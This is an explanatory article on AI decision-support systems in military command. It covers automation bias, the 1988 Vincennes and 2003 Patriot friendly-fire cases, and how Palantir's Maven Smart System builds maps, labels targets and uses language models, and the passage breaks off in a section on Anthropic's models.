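# AI decision-support and mapping systems in military command: Palantir's Maven and the risks of automated reporting to commanders

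## How commanders learn what is happening, and where software enters

Military command software collects reports, sensor data and intelligence and displays them to a commander and staff. Newer versions also label what the sensors record, draft reports and propose plans. Such a program is called a decision-support system. It gathers, sorts or interprets information and may recommend an action, but a person decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The best-known decision-support system in current use is the Maven Smart System (Maven), which the American company Palantir builds for the US military.

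*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s. Programmers wrote the rules of the early ones by hand. Developers now train much of the software on data, and some add a large language model. These AI models are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and draft plans, but they can also state false things fluently. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues) reports that developers have begun to advertise systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

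### Reports, the map and the plan

The commander of a large unit cannot see most of it, let alone the enemy, and depends on reports from others. Each subordinate unit regularly sends up a situation report (SITREP) on its position, strength, supplies and activity. Units report urgent sightings separately, as they happen. The staff compare all this with intelligence from other sources and put the result on a common operating picture, a map display of friendly forces, enemy forces and other relevant facts that is meant to be the same for every headquarters that uses it.

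In practice, the display varies somewhat between headquarters. Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a doctrine manual on command and control, each headquarters tailors it to its own needs, and staff fall back on paper maps and overlays when the network fails. But the headquarters share the underlying data, so a mistake in it can appear on every map at once. Two commanders who compare maps may then mistake the match for confirmation that the data is correct.

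The manual also distinguishes data, which are raw observations, from information, knowledge and understanding. Processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgment turns knowledge into understanding, which commanders are supposed to base their decisions on. Software has long done the processing, and newer systems also do much of the analysis.

Once commanders have a picture of the situation, they choose between courses of action, which are proposed plans for the task. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides the formal procedure into seven steps: the staff receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, war-game them and compare them; the commander approves one; the staff write and send the orders. A commander who has only ten minutes will skip most of these steps and rely on experience.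 Army doctrine permits this, and in fast operations it is the preferred method.

### One vehicle, seen by a drone

In an invented but ordinary case, a battalion's drone films a vehicle under trees beside a road at 10:00. The operator thinks it is a truck towing a gun and reports that by radio. A clerk logs the message. The battalion intelligence officer has to decide whether this is the vehicle that a neighbouring company reported at 9:40. She decides it is new and adds a second symbol to the map. At noon the battalion's situation report includes the line "two guns moving north". At brigade, the next headquarters up, an officer copies the line onto a slide beside similar lines from other units, and the staff conclude that the enemy is bringing artillery towards a river crossing. They offer the brigade commander two courses of action, to attack the guns or to cross somewhere else. At 12:30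 the commander chooses to attack.

By then the vehicle has had two and a half hours to drive away, and most of that delay comes from waiting for the noon report. Misreading could have happened in at least two places. The operator may have mistaken a farm trailer for a gun, and the intelligence officer may have counted one vehicle twice. The omission is harder to notice. The operator said "I think", but the clerk left those words out of the log, so everyone further up read a guess as a fact.

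The U.S. Army lists much the same causes for a wrong picture: late reports, incorrect reports, enemy deception and a changing situation. It also lists some that have more to do with people. Subordinates who fear a commander's reaction hold back bad news, and a headquarters that asks for too many reports wears its units out until they fail to answer an important request.

Artillery units send up a logistics version of the situation report, which lists their stocks, rate of use and needs for the next one to three days. These reports have a particularly poor reputation for completeness and accuracy, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs moved information by hand in spreadsheets and slides, and that the copies at different headquarters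 ended up different. At practically every command they visited or spoke with, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system. The alternative to any new software is therefore a process that already loses and garbles a fair amount of information.

Software can now do most of the steps in the example. An image-recognition model labels the vehicle, and this label is called a computer-vision detection. Another program compares the sighting with earlier ones and merges those that appear to show the same object. The position reaches the map in seconds. A language model drafts the situation report. A planning tool works out which units are in range and ranks the options. People still choose where to send the drone, and the commander still chooses what to do.

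Automated reporting prevents some errors, such as mistyped map references. But it also removes people from the reporting chain who might have noticed something odd in a report, such as a clerk who happened to know about a farm on the road it mentioned.

### Showing, interpreting, summarising, recommending

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the work of these systems into six functions, from taking in data to exchanging it with other military software. Four broader functions are enough to trace an error, and the table applies them to the vehicle under the trees.

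| Function | What the headquarters sees | What someone needs to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Showing data | The drone's video, and a dot at the vehicle's position | The time and place of the recording |
| Interpreting it | A dot labelled "artillery", merged with an earlier sighting | The original image, and both sightings before the merger |
| Summarising it | "Two guns moving north" | Every report behind the sentence, including any the summary leaves out |
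| Recommending action | A ranked list with "attack the guns" at the top | All of the above, plus the rejected options and the basis of the ranking |

Errors in a plain display are often obvious, such as a truck in the middle of a lake or two companies on the same hill, though an old position can look current. Once a model has interpreted an image, most people see only the label, and a wrong label looks the same as a right one. Models commonly attach a confidence score, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such scores "often dubious", because a model can be wrong with high confidence. A model trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes may fail in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may do badly when only blurred ones are available. The operator generally gets no warning of these failures.

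A summary is harder to check than a label on a photograph, because a reader can question a sentence on the page but can't see where the program left a report out. Wrong sentences are also hard to spot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns. A recommendation carries over every mistake in the information it is based on and adds a judgment about what matters most. A plan can't be checked against a photograph and found right or wrong as a label can, and it may simply be worse than one that was never listed. The order and wording of the options also influence the choice, which psychologists call a framing effect. Wood and colleagues think this effect can predispose people to accept a machine's assessment even when the whole decision is formally theirs.

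Wood and colleagues stress that an intelligence tool and a target-recommending tool can make the same error, equally badly, but with different consequences. If software drafts a report that links each sentence to the message behind it, the report is easier to check than a slide somebody retyped. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that the new systems should, in theory, make double-checking easier, but they worry that officers will assume the system "already cross-checks everything" and stop checking for themselves.

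### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

That worry is about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, the model misses a second vehicle, and the analyst does not look for one. In an error of commission, people follow incorrect output, as when the model labels the trailer a gun and the analyst passes the label on with the image open in front of her.

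People accept an automated system's errors partly because they overlook the signs and partly because they think the system knows better, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people must answer for the result, so figures from hospitals or cockpits can't be applied directly to a military headquarters.

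More accurate software does not cure it and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. To see why this is plausible, suppose a model labels 1,000 objects a day and gets 99% of them right, so ten labels a day are wrong. An analyst who opens one image in twenty will find a wrong label about once every two days, or once in every hundred checks. Opening fewer images will seem reasonable to her, even though the model will still mislabel ten objects a day.

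Laboratory studies also suggest that people cope worse with a machine's failure when it had been choosing actions for them than when it had only been analysing information. How far this applies to real command posts is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticise this research, have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

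The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. A staff that has chased two false alarms may ignore a third alert that is correct. Kahn and colleagues note that correcting one failing need not cause the other. A person cannot overtrust a system and be averse to it at the same time, but can avoid both by trusting it about as far as it deserves.

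### Approving and checking

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the same post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reproduce, he wrote that AI tools can shorten processes from hours and sometimes days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but they leave open what the human can find out in the time available.

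A commander can read "attack the guns" and approve it on authority alone, without any means of checking whether the vehicle is a gun. To check, somebody needs the original image, the training to read it, enough time, and preferably a second source that has not passed through the same software.

Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders alone are responsible for what their command does or fails to do, and they cannot simply approve staff products prepared without their input. A commander can ask the captain who wrote a product how he knew what he reported, but if a program compiled it from several hundred messages, there may be nobody in the room who can answer. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a study of how to divide a task between a person and a machine, warns against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors, especially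 when others still hold them responsible for the outcome.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or gives commanders ranked courses of action.

### What a faster decision is worth

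There is a serious military case for speed. The U.S. Army explains that if one commander decides well and sooner than the other, the slower one acts on a situation that no longer exists. Delay also causes errors. If the sighting under the trees had reached the brigade in two minutes instead of two hours, the vehicle would probably still have been there.

If it was a farm trailer, the same two minutes leave almost no time for anyone to discover that. Commanders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, but CSET notes that relying on it introduces a new uncertainty about whether the AI is failing and what would follow if it did.

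A correct picture is useful only if somebody can act on it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of artillery. Software has made it quicker to find targets and assign guns to them, so the guns will run out of ammunition sooner, but resupply still depends on calls, emails and chats between units. Air strikes are slower still because their planning cycle takes 72 hours. Even when the process works perfectly, a strike comes three or four days after the order for it. A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, but not enough for dozens of them. Identifying a target an hour sooner does little for a strike that has to wait its turn in that cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless people also change who decides and who validates.

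They give one small example. A planning tool has to assign four missiles of a certain type to a target. It finds a squadron with two free pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles, and produces a plan at once. But pilots need a specific qualification to use the missile, and the squadron keeps the record of who has it, so somebody has to ask the squadron whether these two pilots are qualified.

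## Two earlier failures: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

Warships and missile batteries had computers that turned radar signals into a picture of the sky long before militaries trained models on drone video. Two failures involving these computers led to detailed official inquiries. In 1988, the computer on the US Navy cruiser Vincennes tracked an airliner correctly, but the crew told their captain the opposite of what it had recorded. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft that a computer had classified as missiles.

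### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles and can track several hundred contacts at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. At 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner's course took it towards the cruiser. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

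Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded every contact second by second.

The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, which armed forces use to tell friend from foe (IFF). Flight 655 sent the same code throughout, in a mode that both airliners and military aircraft use. But about three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor on the Vincennes saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the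 aircraft, but his IFF equipment remained set to receive answers from the original spot. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried an answer to the ship from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator labeled the contact "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers had told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance. By then the ship had broadcast several warnings and received no answer. In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, and Rogers fired.

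The tapes show a steady climb from take-off until the missiles struck. Several of the crew remembered something else:

| Time (GMT) and distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:51, 29 nautical miles | 7,000 feet | 8,000 feet and descending |
| 06:52, 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet | The aircraft had begun to descend |
| 06:53, 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
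| 06:54, 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Others remembered figures close to the recorded ones, but those did not reach Rogers at the end. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, found that the captain's chief air-defence adviser had passed on the reports of a descent without checking them, although the console in front of him showed the altitude rising. The adviser testified about his operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers did not normally read such details from his own console, because he thought the operators were better trained to do it. He was also busy with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship had turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

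### Why the crew reported a descent

The displays made the mistake easier. Rogers and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, which could show a contact's position, course, speed and label but not its altitude. Altitude appeared on small readouts at individual consoles, in a list that also included range. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have mistaken the range, which really was falling, for the altitude. The U.S. Naval Institute (2003) attributed part of the confusion to a display designed for limited bandwidth and computing power.

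The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew used to that pattern would tend to assume that an aircraft it challenged was military, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator, convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

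Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, gave another explanation, based partly on interviews with Rogers. Aegis identifies each contact by a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman then happened to give 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending. Rogers said he asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and accurately read out the data for the A-6 instead of the airliner.

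The tapes support part of this. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered a speed of 445 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380. Fogarty found no second aircraft using the number 4131, but that does not rule out a mix-up over 4474.

But the coordinator kept reporting a descent well after those five seconds, and Crist pointed out that his readout would have shown a climb. The track number may have started the false report and expectation may have kept it going, but that is a guess. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, treats the number mix-up as fact. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, thought the explanation might never be known. She cites the medical team's view, as Rogers reported it, that it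 was "highly implausible" for five or more people to share the same distortion.

Aegis did not record what the crew said to one another inside the ship, and their memories are not much help. Fogarty found that the altitude one man remembered, 7,800 feet, matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, when it was falling into the sea.

### How the wrong report reached the Pentagon

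Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. His radar showed a gradual climb, and his crew detected no emissions typical of an F-14. According to Cox, Carlson kept his judgment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, agreed to the engagement from his flagship in Bahrain, where he had no usable real-time data link to check the reports from the Vincennes.

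Twenty-five minutes after the shooting, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours later, its situation report still described the aircraft as an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. A Los Angeles Times article, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, later compared both claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted them. The evidence was on tapes aboard the ship, but a courier had to take them to a Navy laboratory in Virginia for analysts to read.

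The Vincennes case is one of the strongest arguments for automated reporting. A situation report that took its figures straight from Aegis would have given the correct altitude and speed almost at once. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

But the same automatic report would have sent the label "F-14" up the chain, because an operator had already typed it in. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it settled the issue, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings.

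### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

In 2003 the US Army and its allies used Patriot mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and counted eight successes and one probable success. It also examined three cases of friendly fire.

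On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's software classified a contact by its flight path and other features, including whether it answered an IFF query. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

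The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had, in effect, taught Patriot crews automation bias. It trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it concentrated on generic threats, with little attention to recognising false alarms.

The software already counted a missing IFF reply as one reason to classify a contact as hostile, so the IFF query was not an independent check, though it may have seemed like one. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault that might not trigger any warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was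 still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no view of the wider air traffic.

In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not reconstruct that engagement step by step, and the panel cautioned that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In the remaining incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the pilot, who took the battery for an enemy one, bombed a radar in response.

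### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, which would leave no time to discuss each contact, but it was poorly suited to Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties there in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles Patriot engaged.

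With such a ratio, even a very small error rate becomes dangerous. Suppose the software had misclassified just one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over the campaign, it would have displayed about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the warnings would have been wrong. At one in 1,000, there would have been 41 false missiles, and more than four-fifths of the warnings would have been wrong. A crew that had practised only against incoming missiles would not have learned how often a warning could be false.

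Besides the software, the panel blamed the encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably combine their tracks, though officers tended to assume that such sharing was routine.

### Opposite errors and the reforms

Aegis measured and displayed the airliner's altitude. As Crowe pointed out, the system was not presented as able to recognise aircraft types, and people identified the airliner. In the Patriot failures, the software itself identified the aircraft.

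On the Vincennes, anyone who checked the right console would have seen that the report was false. A Patriot operator who checked his screen again would have seen the same missile symbol, because the system itself had misclassified the aircraft. To catch the mistake, he needed information from outside the system, such as a call from headquarters about returning aircraft, or another half-minute to watch the track change. Getting the machine's data directly would have helped Rogers, but a more senior officer who received Patriot's classification would have received the same error.

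The reforms followed the same division. For Aegis, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF query that would follow the selected aircraft as it moved. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also called for a stronger air-defence position on the Vincennes, relieving the captain's adviser of his radio-talker duties, and exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, approved the recommendations as amended by the senior commanders and sent them to the Navy for action. The task force also revised its radio warnings, whose older wording had not made clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.

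Nobody received a formal punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser for failing to check the information he gave the captain, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. The Navy did study stress, in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In tests, experienced teams still mixed up similar track numbers, and sometimes remembered a descending aircraft as climbing or the reverse.

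After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The inquiry's recommendations also included closer coordination between airspace planners and the people running operations. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

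The Defense Science Board recommended that the US Army repair the encrypted IFF, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and connect Patriot to other radars. It also wanted to give operators more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. Such control takes time, and the automatic procedure existed because a heavy missile attack leaves crews very little time to act. The panel expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at once, so a crew might need to fire at one contact within seconds and stop to question the next.

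## How the Maven Smart System builds a commander's map

Aegis and Patriot each built a picture of the sky, mainly from radar. The Maven Smart System also covers the ground and the sea, and combines radar with drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly units. Its users can select an object on the map, choose a weapon and issue an order without leaving the program.

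Much of the public detail comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The explainer draws on public demonstrations, news reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and documents that Palantir has not published. Most of the description therefore comes from Palantir, which sells the software, or from the officials who buy it.

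### From Project Maven to a Palantir product

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military data. It started with computer vision because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more footage than analysts could watch. Satellites also collect more images than analysts can review. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

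Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project day to day and, as Manson told Tech Policy Press, supplied much of its vision. Developers trained the image-recognition models on at least four million human-labelled pictures of warships and other military objects, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*.

Google supplied some of the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the military work. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

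At first, units added the labels from those algorithms to whatever program they already used to view drone footage. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a purpose-built platform. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System.

The Pentagon continued to treat the labels and the display as separate jobs, so a wrong label may come from a model trained by a different organisation from the one that built the display. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, produced computer-vision models for Maven, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that office to take over all oversight of the Maven Smart System.

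### From 179 feeds to one map

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding its version of Maven in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

Many of these sources use formats that were not designed to work together. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes relied on printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor recalls that they spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. His figures are an impression, but they fit the accounts of spreadsheets and slides that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco collected.

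Software has to turn all this into one form before it can draw a map. Palantir calls its common data model an "ontology", which lists the types of thing the data can describe and the relations between them. A vehicle, a unit and an airfield would each be an object. An object has properties, such as a position and a time, and links to other objects, such as the unit a vehicle belongs to. The ontology also defines what users may do to an object, for example confirm it as a target.

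The vehicle in the earlier example, which a drone filmed under trees at 10:00, might enter such a system twice. The drone sends video, its own position and the direction of its camera, and software uses these to calculate where the vehicle is. The neighbouring company's 9:40 sighting is a text message with a map reference and the word "truck". Before either arrives, engineers have to decide that "truck" in one feed and "vehicle" in the other are the same type of object, decide how to convert one kind of coordinate into the other, and check that both clocks use the same time zone. They do this once for each feed and the software applies their decisions to every message, so if they get a time zone wrong, the time of every sighting from that feed will be wrong.

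Next, a person or the software has to decide whether the two records describe the same truck. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so any similar vehicle within that distance could be the one from 9:40. The software can make a column of guns appear as one gun by merging too many records, or one gun appear as several by merging too few. In the earlier example, the battalion intelligence officer made this judgment, and her commander could ask her why. CSIS does not explain what rule Maven applies.

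The US military has also struggled to see where its own units are because their navigation data comes from so many places, as Albon (2024) explains in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. In May 2024, Andrew Locke of Palantir told reporters that Maven combines position data from several sources and puts the result on a map that leaders can use to direct their forces.

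In its documentation, Palantir promises users "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", meaning that when one headquarters changes an object, the others see the change. But a live map can still show old information. A drone's position from two seconds ago may appear beside a building that an analyst last examined two years ago, and both will look equally current unless the screen marks the difference.

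### The yellow box

Computer-vision models search the video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Blue boxes mark friendly forces or places the military must not strike, according to *Project Maven*. A person reviews the label in the same program and confirms or rejects it. In the example, a yellow box would appear around the vehicle under the trees, and an analyst would look at the picture inside it.

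The analyst answers a narrower question than the one the commander cares about. She may correctly confirm that the object is a truck without knowing whose it is.

Software usually draws a box around an object only if the model's confidence score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, vehicles that score 51% and 99% get the same box, while one that scores 49% gets none. The analyst can reject a doubtful box, but she has no particular reason to look for a vehicle that has no box. Lowering the threshold would reveal more real vehicles, but also more false detections, such as farm trailers. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides the balance between missed vehicles and false detections.

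The table sets out how far CSIS's account, including the demonstrations it describes, establishes what a Maven user can see.

| What the user might want to know | What the account establishes |
|---|---|
| What the object is and where | On the screen, as a labelled box and a place on the map |
| The picture behind the label | On the screen, for a person to review |
| What other sensors recorded there | Available from the same map, if the user looks |
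| How confident the model was | Not mentioned |
| How old the picture or record is | Some feeds are live; no mention of how the screen marks older material |
| Whether the sources conflict | Not mentioned |
| How soon each weapon could strike, its distance and its fuel | On the screen in the demonstrations |

A buyer or legislator who relied on the public account could not tell whether Maven shows analysts which labels are doubtful. Maven may still display the omitted information, since an explainer could easily leave out a routine feature such as a timestamp in the corner of an image.

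Conflicts between sources probably matter most, because merging records tends to remove them. Suppose the drone's model labels the vehicle "artillery", but the company reported it as a truck in its 9:40 message. The software could keep the newer label or the one from the more trusted source, and either way the map would show a single symbol. It could also show both labels and let the analyst decide, which is the only way she would know the sources disagreed.

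### Choosing a weapon

After the user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, guns or other weapons for the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

For the vehicle under the trees, the screen might list a gun battery 20 kilometres away that can fire in four minutes, and an armed drone that needs ten minutes to arrive but has fuel to circle for an hour. If the options are ranked only by time, the guns come first, even if the commander would prefer the drone because it allows another look at the vehicle before deciding. CSIS reports that Maven includes information about friendly forces and nearby civilians in the same interface, but does not explain whether the ranking takes them into account or whether the person reading the list has to do so.

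The user then orders the strike in Maven and watches the effects through the same sensor feeds. The feeds are good for checking whether the weapon hit, but less good for checking whether it hit the right target, since a burnt-out farm trailer can look much like a burnt-out gun from above.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from finding a target to acting on it had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that he later put the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten". Each transfer between systems took time and could introduce a mistyped coordinate.

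The share of the remaining work left to people depends on the customer. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026 about the software underneath Maven. Parts of this software can run automatically up to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting within the law.

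A Palantir representative gave Rozouvan an example in which the software sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a radio network that military aircraft, ships and ground units use to exchange data. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

Two people take part in that strike, the pilot and the person who approves the target. The pilot may provide a second check on the target if the aircraft's own sensors show the vehicle. Otherwise, the pilot has only the coordinates that the software sent and can't tell a gun from a trailer any better than the computer can. The pilot could still refuse for other reasons, such as friendly aircraft in the way.

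The example comes from the supplier's explanation of what its product can do, so it does not show that US forces use Maven this way. Rozouvan also reports that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

### What the language models do

Image recognition accounts for the boxes. For text, Maven uses large language models, which it reaches through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). According to the unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed, AIP gives Maven's users several tools:

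- Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, and does other analysis with them.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets staff who cannot program build and test functions that call on a language model.

Another feature deals with foreign disclosure, the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with which ally. It includes a library of the relevant policies, which a language model helps users search, and automatically sends releasable products to partners.

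In 2023 Palantir used an invented scenario to show how such tools might assist a commander's staff. An analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, the assistant supplies information and proposes courses of action, and the analyst moves parts of the plan forward from the same window. These features were planned at the time, and more recent evidence suggests that Maven now has something like them. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. He also said the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. In March 2026 Palantir described a case in which drone detections went into Maven and an assistant then recommended next steps.

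An assistant that works this way draws its answers from labels that may be wrong. Suppose an officer asks how many guns moved north that morning. If the analyst confirmed the trailer as artillery at 10:00, the assistant will count it as a gun. The total will match the database but include a gun that was really a trailer. Making the model cite its sources, the usual remedy for invented facts, would help only if the officer followed the citation back to the picture.

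Few people will have time to do that often. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people a full eight-hour day. "Processes" could mean anything from storing a page to summarising it, so the figure doesn't show how many summaries reach a commander.

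### Anthropic and its replacements

Palantir gets its language models from other companies. Its customers on commercial networks can choose from a catalogue of models, but Maven runs on classified networks, where few were available. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to these networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions until 2026.

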